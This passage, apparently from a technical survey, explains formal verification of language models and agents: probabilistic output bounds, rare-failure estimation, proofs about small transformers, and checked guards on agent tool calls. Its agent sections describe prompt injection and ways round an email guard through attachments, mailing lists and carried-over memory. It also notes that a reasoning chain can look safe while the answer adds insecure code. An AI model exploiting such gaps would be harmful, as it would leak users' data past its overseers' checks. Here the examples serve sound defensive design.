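| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The results depended more on the task than on the size of the model. BEAVER left 6% of the privacy cases unresolved, 21% of the toxicity cases and 46% of the secure code cases. An email address is short, and the models put most of their probability on a few candidates, while a line of code can continue in many ways. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes on secure code and toxicity. By working on 32 prompts at once, BEAVER processed all 300 in under 25 minutes, using one graphics chip for most models and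 two for the largest.

For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a verifier that draws whole answers at random. It is also sound, because it adjusts the bounds by the exact probability of each new answer. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky, using less than a quarter of the forward passes. On secure code, it certified 1.2 times as many, using about two thirds of the passes. On privacy, the results were nearly the same, but random drawing took 13 times as many passes. Random drawing needs a forward pass for every token of every answer, and repeated answers don't tighten the bounds.

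This comparison leaves out ordinary statistical sampling. If 29 sampled answers contain no violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 10%, using the formula behind the 3/n bound. At 32 tokens each, those answers take 928 forward passes, somewhat fewer than BEAVER's average of about 1,140 on secure code. Prompts with violation rates close to the threshold would need more samples. But with such a lenient threshold, BEAVER's main advantage over sampling is certainty rather than reduced computation.

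### Where the certainty runs out

A stricter threshold would require BEAVER to resolve more of the tree, and this soon becomes expensive. Wadhwa and colleagues ran the smallest model on secure code with three tolerances:

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Probability left unresolved | Prompts left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39% | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25% | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15% | 99 |

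Making the tolerance ten times smaller takes about five times as many forward passes and reduces the unresolved share by little more than a third. If both trends continued, bringing that share down to 0.1% would take over a hundred billion forward passes per prompt for 32-token answers. This rough extrapolation suggests that the method can't prove that failures are rare when a model has many ways of wording an answer.

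Good behaviour can be hard to certify for the same reason. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and BEAVER can't enumerate all the chains, so Wadhwa and colleagues drew 500 at random for each task and ran BEAVER on the answer that followed each one. On toxicity, 301 of the chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse, yet BEAVER certified only one of the answers that followed as safe. A refusal has many possible wordings, and each was too unlikely for BEAVER to resolve.

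On secure code, the same model drafted code that passed the security check in 164 reasoning chains, but BEAVER certified the answer as risky after 80 of them. A reader who judged the model by its reasoning would have missed this risk. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer then added it.

Even tight bounds apply only to one exact prompt, and only if the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, which engineers call temperature 1. Many services lower the temperature or discard unlikely tokens, which changes the probabilities. The verifier needs the probability of each next token, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface, although the company can.

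The result also depends on the oracle. The privacy oracle detects email addresses with a text pattern, so it would probably miss one spelled out as "name at company dot com". The proof treats the computed probabilities as exact, although Wadhwa and colleagues saw them vary slightly from run to run. This is a mild form of the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues exploited in image classifiers.

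### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) reduces the tree more simply. At each step, its tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share α, or until it has k of them. It sends the remaining probability to a dead-end state. The result is a Markov chain like those for the frozen lake, with one state for each text. A scoring function gives each text a number, for instance for its sentiment or its lean towards male or female terms, and Storm checks a PCTL formula about the scores.

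One test covered Mistral-7B's five-token continuations of "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. LLMChecker calculated a probability of 0.0365 that the text would lean towards men and 0.0030 that it would lean towards women. Generating the chain of 255,085 states for the first figure took over six hours, and Storm took another seven to build and check it.

These figures are exact for the reduced chain but not for the model. With α at 0.8, each step can discard up to a fifth of the probability, so five steps can discard up to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and more if the limit k applies first. Some of the discarded texts may also favour men, so 0.0365 is a lower bound for the model. In a shorter test on Gemma-2B, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the reported probability from 0.004 to 0.005. For Gemma-7B, LLMChecker reported zero from a chain of 94 states, but this doesn't show that biased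 text is impossible.

LLMChecker can therefore show that a model is risky but not that it is safe. Counting the dead-end states as possible violations would give the missing upper bound on the probability of a violation, as BEAVER does with the tokens it drops.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also bounds the probability of harm only from below. Its search method uses the model's internal activations to find harmful answers quickly. In one test, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million, while ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer. The sample gave an upper bound of about 5%, at 95% confidence, so the true probability could lie anywhere between two bounds that are five orders of magnitude apart.

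### From one prompt to many

A result for one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, none of them meant to trick the models being tested. For one request about spreading prejudice, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance for one of the rewordings.

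Nobody can verify every prompt that people might type, but a tester can draw prompts at random from a defined collection and verify each one. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with 300 prompts per task, drawing the privacy prompts from a collection of 10,000 made by combining 50 requests with randomly varied instructions. BEAVER certified 153 of the 300 as risky for Qwen3-4B, which implies with 95% confidence that between 45% and 57% of the collection is risky. The uncertainty in this estimate comes only from the random choice of prompts, because each verdict is proved.

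When some prompts remain open, only the lower end of such an interval bounds the true share, because open prompts may also be risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on secure code, BEAVER certified 155 prompts as risky and 25 as safe, and left the rest open. At least 46% of that collection is risky, and the true share could be far higher.

These collections are small enough that sampling was hardly necessary. At the average speed Wadhwa and colleagues report, verifying all 10,000 privacy prompts for one model would take a little over an hour and give an exact count. Sampling is necessary when the collection is too large to list. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language for describing such collections as graphs of text. Its software draws random parts of the graph, turns them into prompts, and guarantees that the draws are independent, as the statistics require.

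As with any sample, the certificate applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, not to an attacker's.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Operators of a service that answers a billion prompts a day also need to know about failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk of such failures by extrapolating from test prompts. It measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities differ between prompts even if every test answer is harmless, and the paper uses the highest ones to predict how quickly the risk grows as the number of prompts increases.

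The method assumes that, for large n, the elicitation probability p that one prompt in n exceeds follows

log(1/n) = a × s + b, where s = −log(−log p).

The researchers fit a and b to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the line. Suppose the level that one prompt in 100 exceeds is 10^−6, and the level that one in 1,000 exceeds is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten:

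| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 0.02 (forecast) |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest prompt, 34% of the forecasts were too low. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways.

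The formula could fail badly if a few prompts behave differently from all the others, as the one harmful combination among 2^40 does in the first section.

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure the individual probabilities. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and correcting for the alteration. Each harmful answer x counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in the original model and q(x) its probability in the altered one. If a harmful answer has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.5 in the altered one, about half of the draws produce it. Each of those counts as 0.0002, so the average over all draws is about 0.0001.

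This method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. The paper's brute-force tests show why such small probabilities matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when each was randomly sampled 10,000 times.

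Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model to make the rare event common. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion whose probability they could work out independently. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so even the bad estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

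Importance sampling will probably miss a kind of harmful answer that the original model can give but the altered model seldom produces. The estimate will then be too low, and these averages can hide the error.

Both of these methods need access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It picks out the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, searches nearby for prompts that produce more extreme ones, and repeats. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, four stages reach prompts as rare as one in 10,000. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries, but only to measure excessively long answers. They used a formula to generate the prompts from random numbers, and they warn against reading the results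 as rates in real use.

### What a grammar guarantees

Software can also restrict what the model can write. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are well formed, such as the rules of a programming language. At each step, a filter works out which tokens could still lead to a well-formed text and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the filter is correct, every finished answer obeys the grammar, whatever the prompt, the temperature or the model's weights. Proving this involves only the filter, so it takes no more work for a large model than for a small one.

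Suppose a grammar restricts a shop's chatbot to writing "refund" followed by a whole number from 0 to 50. No customer can then talk it into writing a refund of 51 euros. But the grammar doesn't ensure that the customer deserves the refund, and if it also allows a free-text comment, the comment can contain anything. A length limit can cut an answer off before it is complete. The guarantee holds only while the grammar is enforced, and Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove such protections.

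A grammar can even make bad answers more likely. Suppose a model would write "Pay nothing" 89.1% of the time, "Refuse" 10% and "Pay 50" 0.9%, and the grammar allows only "Refuse" and "Pay 50". The model still begins with "Pay" 90% of the time, because the grammar allows that word as the start of "Pay 50". The grammar then blocks "nothing" and leaves only "50", so the chance of "Pay 50" rises from 0.9% to 90%.

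A small grammar makes the remaining behaviour easy to check. The refund chatbot has only 51 possible answers, so a verifier can compute the exact probability of each one for a given prompt.

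## Small transformers proved correct for all inputs

BEAVER covers the possible answers to one prompt, but a user can type any prompt. If a model reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can run the model on all of them. If it reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible inputs, which is too many to run, so a proof about all of them has to use the structure of the network's weights.

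Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this structure to find out what algorithm a trained network uses. Jason Gross came to the subject from formal verification, and during his doctorate he helped verify the encryption code behind secure websites, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove things about it with less computation than running it on every input.

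### The largest of four numbers

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has about 8,300 weights. On average, a model answers correctly on 99.92% of all possible inputs and incorrectly on about 13,000.

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The attention step gives each token a score s, then converts it to a weight by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to average what the tokens contribute. The small transformers in this section have one attention step and little else.

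The researchers found that the attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. For the input 5, 62, 40, 61, the 62 gets about 77% of the weight and the 61 gets nearly all the rest. Each token mainly raises the output score for its own number, so the model returns 62.

### From 17 million inputs to 87,000 combinations

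Jason Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies based on this explanation. Each calculates a share of all inputs on which the model is certain to be right. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

One strategy, the cubic proof, works as follows:

1. Compare the right answer with any wrong one. Apart from a division by a positive number, the right answer's lead is a sum with one term per token.
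2. Take the input 10, 40, 62, 5, and suppose that 62 adds 10 to the lead, the final 5 takes away 1, 40 takes away 2 and 10 takes away 0.5. The lead is 6.5. With two 40s and no 10 it would be 5, and with two 10s and no 40 it would be 8. The mixed input lies halfway between, so if the model is right on both simpler inputs, it is right on the mixed one.
3. The verifier therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 such combinations, each with a few variants for how often the third number appears.
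4. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the verifier assumes the worst order every time.
5. It counts the inputs whose simpler versions all pass.

This proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input. The proof loses 4.6 percentage points to worst-case assumptions such as the one about order.

Shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a single worst case, which works because such numbers get little attention. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

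| Strategy | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The averaging trick doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation. Suppose one part of the lead equals the largest number m, and another equals −m, give or take 1. Their sum is never below −1, but a verifier that adds the worst case of each part gets −64, because it uses m = 0 for the first and m = 63 for the second. The trick avoids this by moving the second part's average for each m into the first part.

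### Why small errors loosen the bound

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with one score for each pair of last token and attended token. One pattern, that larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The researchers understand this pattern but not the remainder, which looks like noise. A proof has to assume that the remainder does the most damage possible.

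If the verifier calculates the whole table first, the leftover part is small. But the table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out is some of the computation a shorter proof tries to avoid. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The resulting bound on accuracy was vacuous, meaning true but useless, like "at least 0%".

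A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for a total of 10.

Jason Gross and colleagues also estimated how many free numbers each explanation left unexplained. Proofs that left fewer unexplained were generally shorter. Among proofs of the same type, bounds tended to be tighter for models in which the main pattern was more dominant. So the link between understanding and proof length seems real, at least for this task.

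### Other toy tasks

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. It has 512 ReLU units, which the earlier models lacked. The researchers found that these units approximate the area under a curve, with each unit supplying one rectangle. This let them use the rectangles' widths to bound the error for all inputs without running the model on any of them.

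The actual error was 3% to 5% of the typical area, but the proved bound was 48% to 70%. The errors partly cancel where some rectangles are too wide and their neighbours too narrow, but the researchers had no computationally efficient way to prove by how much.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, which are not transformers, to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The task has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input, but for roughly half of the networks the proven lower bound was 0%.

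Many of the failures were informative, because those networks did not work the way the explanation said. An explanation from earlier work gave vacuous bounds for all 100. That work had supported it with experiments that altered parts of a network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit. A vacuous bound doesn't refute an explanation, since the proof may be clumsy, but a tight bound is strong evidence for it.

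### Proofs about models that read text

In all these tasks, a computer can still run every input. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, proved a result that covers too many inputs to run. They trained a one-layer transformer on news articles and gave it a long fixed text, such as "what is it" repeated many times, followed by a line from *Hamlet* and a question mark. For some fixed texts, they proved that the model's next token is the same for all possible orders of the words in the line, which number more than 10^21.

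The proof bounds how much attention the *Hamlet* words can get in any order, and uses that to bound how far any output score can move. If the top token leads by 4 and every score can move by less than 2, it stays on top. The method extends to deeper models in principle, but Stambler and colleagues say the bounds are then too loose to be useful. The property they proved is also a defect, because the model ignores word order that could matter.

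Another problem is that people had to write the earlier proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a list of features. The test model writes children's stories and has 33 million parameters. The proof carries errors from layer to layer by the rule

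new bound = K × old bound + error of this layer,

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 10 and each layer adds an error of only 0.01, the bound after four layers is about 11. The paper reports useful bounds for single layers of ordinary units, but only vacuous ones for the whole model.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used a larger model and changed its design. Somani trained a network the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, removed a normalisation step that is hard to verify, and replaced some of the attention with short readable programs. This produced a three-connection circuit that decides whether a quotation should end with a single or double quote mark. A solver proved the circuit correct on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

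Running 1,280 prompts would show nearly as much about the answers as the proof does. The solver also proves that each decision stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in the numbers from which the model computes its output. Somani says that the proof doesn't apply to the unmodified model, and reports a counterexample outside the list. A similar task with brackets needed all 144 of the model's attention heads, so there was no small circuit to verify.

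### Swapping words

Other researchers try to prove local robustness for text, where the changes are swapped words instead of altered pixels. Word swaps produce too many versions of a sentence to check one by one, so the usual approach is to define a region around each word's embedding and use bound propagation to limit what the network can output across those regions.

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks because attention multiplies uncertain quantities together. Suppose two tokens each get a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and both carry the value 10. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average is exactly 10. A verifier that tracks the weights separately gets a range from 8 to 12 and passes that range to the next layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses sets that keep the sum of the weights at 1. *Conic Certification of Transformer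 Attention* (2026) also attempts to certify this step.

Kaulen and colleagues report that general tools such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT accept transformers. However, many of the problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved in 2026 involved small vision transformers. For text, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) notes that an earlier method based on ranges worked well only when at most two words were substituted. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) penalised models during training for reacting sharply to word changes, which raised the share of inputs proved robust by up to 23.4% over earlier methods.

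*CluCERT* (2025) applies a form of randomized smoothing to large language models. Its certificates are statistical because they rely on 1,000 variants of each input, made by substituting words.

Specifying the property to verify is as much of a problem as verifying it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) defines robustness as a maximum distance from each word's embedding, and suggests that a large enough distance would cover synonym swaps. But words that appear in similar sentences, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar embeddings. A region wide enough to include the synonyms of "good" may also include "bad", and a sentiment classifier should change its answer there. Most points in the region don't correspond to any word, so a counterexample may be an input that no text can produce.

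*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a list of synonyms instead and includes every mixture of their embeddings. This excludes "bad", but a listed synonym may still not fit the sentence. Replacing a single word this way changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so no verifier could prove the model robust in those cases.

### Will better understanding make these proofs scale?

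Researchers usually explain a large model by studying a simpler stand-in network that imitates one of its layers, so the explanation is only as accurate as the imitation. In their main result, Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far GPT-2's layers can differ from their stand-ins. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when words were swapped.

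These proofs also cover one layer at a time. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff took the internal states from sample runs and verified the region between them. To join the layers into one proof, they would have to show that everything leaving one layer falls inside the region verified for the next, but at the sixth layer the region was about five times too small. *BlockCert* (2025) combines the errors of all the layers of a larger model, TinyLlama, using a computer-checked theorem. But it measured each layer's error on examples, so the total is not guaranteed to hold for all inputs.

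The lasting obstacle is probably the length of the proofs, not the human work of writing them. Claude models wrote most of the numerical part of Wang and Abdulaziz's proofs about planners and could presumably write proofs about networks too, but they can't write a short proof where none exists. Jason Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network doesn't build up from layer to layer. They suggest arguments about typical behaviour instead of the worst case, which might scale but would give up the guarantee about rare inputs.

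The other option, which currently looks more promising, is to train networks that are easier to prove things about. Before Somani replaced attention with readable programs, the other changes to the model had raised its average prediction error on web text only from 3.13 to 3.21. But training can undo such work. In a small model with these programs, ordinary retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the programs, and a special training method was needed to make the model depend on them.

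## Agents whose tool calls are limited by checked rules

Proofs about a transformer's weights have so far covered only small models. But a language-model agent can change files, accounts or other people's inboxes only through its tools. The model writes a request, such as "send this email", and an ordinary program carries it out. Engineers can therefore leave the model unverified and prove properties of that program, its permissions and its guards, which are checks outside the model that block forbidden actions.

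Such a proof treats the model as a nondeterministic choice, assuming that at every step it may request any of its tools with any input. This assumption covers anything a real model could request, so the result holds whichever model the operator installs and whatever anyone types to it. The search of a planner's domain model relied on the same idea. *AgentVerify* (2026) applies it to agents, describing the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine that ordinary software defines.

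### Two tools and one rule

Suppose an AI office assistant has one tool that reads a file and another that sends an email. Every file is labelled confidential or ordinary, and every email address is either inside or outside the company. Under the rule, the assistant may not send any email to an outside address after it has read a confidential file.

The agent can make infinitely many different tool calls, since an email can contain any text, but only four kinds matter for this rule. The guard has to remember only one fact, whether the agent has read a confidential file. That gives three states:

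- *Clean*: the agent has read no confidential file.
- *Exposed*: it has read one, and has sent nothing outside since.
- *Leaked*: it has sent an email outside after reading one.

The agent starts in Clean. The table shows where each kind of call leads when the guard is on.

| State | Read ordinary file | Read confidential file | Email inside | Email outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Exposed | Clean | Clean |
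| Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Blocked |

No entry leads to Leaked, so no run of any length breaks the rule. Without the guard, the last entry would be Leaked, and the verifier would find a counterexample in two steps.

The proof also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. If instructions in a file lead the model to try to email the company's secrets to a stranger, the guard still blocks the email.

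The guard also blocks harmless emails. After reading a confidential contract, the agent can't tell a client that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, because the guard can't detect whether the text came from the contract. As with the rover that never sent its results, the engineer should check that useful runs remain possible. Here they do, as long as the agent sends its outside emails before it reads the contract.

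### The attachment

Now suppose the email tool has an attachment field that takes a file name. In the Clean state, the agent writes to an outside address and attaches the salary list. It has never read the list, so the guard lets the email through.

The proof was correct about the table, but the table had no column for attachments. The specification was also wrong, because an agent could attach a file it had not read without breaking the rule as worded. The fix is to count attaching a file as reading it and to make the guard check the attachment before the email is sent.

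Other leaks would remain. An inside address may belong to a mailing list that includes an outside contractor. If the guard starts each conversation in Clean but the agent keeps its notes, the agent can read a secret in one conversation and send it in the next. Somebody may have saved a confidential file without its label. Each of these is easy to fix once an engineer has thought of it, but the verifier can't find a leak through a channel that is missing from its model.

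### Shields

The email guard only has to check the next action, because the agent can always comply by not sending. Some systems need a guard that checks further ahead. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, as Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their solution is a shield, a guard that an algorithm computes in advance from the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings.

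One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned policy opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The algorithm treats this as a game between the policy, which sets the valve, and the surroundings, which choose the flows:

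1. Combine the rule and the model of the tank into one transition system. A state records the water level and how long the valve has had its present setting. For the tank this gives 602 states.
2. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
3. Mark a state as lost if, whatever the policy does there, the surroundings can push the system into a lost state. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
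4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to another remaining state whatever the surroundings do.

If the valve must stay open for one more second, 98 litres is unsafe because the level could reach 100, which the rule forbids. With two seconds left, 96 litres is already unsafe. Opening the valve commits the policy to keeping it open for three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The shield also keeps an open valve from closing until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

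The shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or after it and replace any unsafe action with a safe one. The second arrangement works with a finished policy that was built without the shield. Both resemble the safety filter for vehicles, but they use a finite game instead of equations of motion.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield enforces the rule and blocks only actions that, according to the model, could lead to a violation. If the real valve let in 3 litres per second, more than the model assumes, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed. In the paper's experiments, the shielded policies earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster.

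Checking a language-model agent's tool calls may also require looking ahead. Suppose an agent is limited to 50 tool calls and must close every network port it opens. A guard that checks only the current call would let the agent open a port on its fiftieth call, with none left to close it, while a shield would forbid opening the port.

### Permissions that a solver can analyse

Companies have hundreds of permission rules, and rules that each look reasonable may together allow something nobody intended. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a language of the same name for writing such rules. Most of the team worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each rule permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and any request that a rule forbids, even if another rule permits it.

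In *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the IT company Classmethod describes a rule that lets a user with the role "refund-agent" use the refund tool if the amount is below 200. Suppose a colleague later adds a rule that lets support staff use every tool, so a support worker's agent can refund 5,000. An engineer can use a solver to check whether the rules permit any request for a refund of 200 or more, and the solver returns the support worker's request as a counterexample. If the engineer then adds a rule forbidding all such refunds, the solver proves that the rules no longer permit any.

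This analysis is sound and complete, and it covers every possible request rather than a list of test cases. In Cutler and colleagues' experiments, answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average. They checked the main properties of Cedar's design in the proof language Lean, but relied on extensive random testing to show that the working program matches it.

Solvers also compare versions of a policy. In one example, a rewritten rule was supposed to stop interns from creating to-do lists. The solver returned a request showing that the new rule also stopped interns from seeing lists they already owned.

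AWS now sells a guard that limits agents' tool calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code checks each call against the customer's policies before allowing it. How many tasks the agent can still finish depends on those policies and on how well it handles refused calls.

The guarantee applies to each request separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar is stateless by design, which limits rules that depend on the order of actions. The email rule is one of these. An engineer could have another program record whether the agent has read a confidential file and pass that fact to Cedar with each request. The solver would then prove that Cedar refuses outside emails whenever the record is "yes", but not that the other program always updates the record.

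Newer languages can express rules that depend on what an agent has already done. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* introduces Dogwood, whose rules can limit how often an agent uses a tool and require certain calls to come first. *Agenra* (2026) presents another such language, built around a verified core.

### Rules that run code

AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), omits the solver to gain flexibility. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the software asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider.

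The software checks the conditions before the action happens, so a rule always fires when its conditions hold. But each condition is ordinary program code, and nothing proves that a function named "is to family member" recognises family members, so the guarantee depends on that code being correct.

Without AgentSpec, agents on a benchmark for household robots carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, at rates of up to 79% in a category. With it, they carried out none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks they completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the benchmark's own risks, so the drop to zero shows only that the rules stop hazards the researchers anticipated.

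### Separating instructions from data

The email guard records that the agent has read a secret but not where the secret went. CaMeL, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, tracks this. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads untrusted material, such as incoming emails, and extracts the values the program needs, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each call.

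If the interpreter is correct, an untrusted email can't add a call that the program doesn't contain. The email can still supply a false value, such as a fraudster's bank account number. The interpreter therefore needs the record of sources so that a policy can block payments to an account number that came from an email.

In the office example, a policy of this kind could let the agent announce the new meeting time after reading the contract, because no part of the message came from the contract. It would still block a summary of the contract. The design can therefore block fewer tasks than the one-fact guard, but it can't do others, because the first model has to write its program before the data is read. For example, "Do whatever the to-do list in my inbox says" is a reasonable request, but CaMeL prevents the agent from taking instructions from data.

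### One plan or every plan

All of these guards act on whatever the agent requests. Some researchers instead verify a single plan before the agent starts. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate a written plan into a transition system and the plan's goal into temporal logic, then ran the model checker NuSMV on the result.

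With GPT-5 as the translator, the method judged 95.9% of plans correctly, excluding the 6.9% whose translations were unusable. When GPT-5 read and judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6% of the time. Using the model checker added a translation step that could introduce errors, and it helped little on a fixed plan, because such a plan has only one possible run. Ramani and colleagues also found translated plans that passed the check without fully capturing the original meaning.

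Even a perfect check of this kind covers only one plan. A new request will produce another, and the agent may depart from the checked plan when a website returns an error.

Although *AgentVerify* gives a general definition, its experiments also do not cover every plan. They tested the method on recordings of an agent in 15 invented scenarios. In some of the harder ones, the agent read a file, transformed the data and then emailed it, so no single step looked wrong. The method gave the right verdict about 87% of the time, a figure that measures how well it detects violations that have already happened.

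Developers can check every plan if they fix in advance which steps may follow which. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentProof, a tool that extracts a graph of the permitted sequences from an agent's program and searches all its paths. The tool took under a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 55% failed a rule about human approval.

The survey of 38 studies concludes that guards for agents that plan as they go offer guarantees for only a single step or a short horizon. This seems too pessimistic for rules like the one about emails, where each step is safe if the previous state was safe, and the guard can always block an action. A one-step check therefore protects runs of any length. The survey's conclusion does hold for rules that require foresight, and for any guarantee that the agent will finish its task.

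### Turning sentences into rules

Somebody has to write the rules in a form that can be checked, and most companies have theirs in ordinary prose. The survey's low figures for translated planning problems come from one benchmark, and the lowest is for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The survey rates this evidence as very low certainty, as it does for seven of the nine main claims it examines.

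Newer results are better. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compared generated Cedar policies with independently prepared correct ones on 200 cases. A model that wrote the policy directly got 66% exactly right, while the paper's system, using the same model, got 89%.

The system first breaks the requirements into small statements, and a person or another model approves each one. It uses the approved statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The model then writes the policy, and whenever the solver finds a request that the policy wrongly allows or refuses, the system returns the policy to the model for repair.

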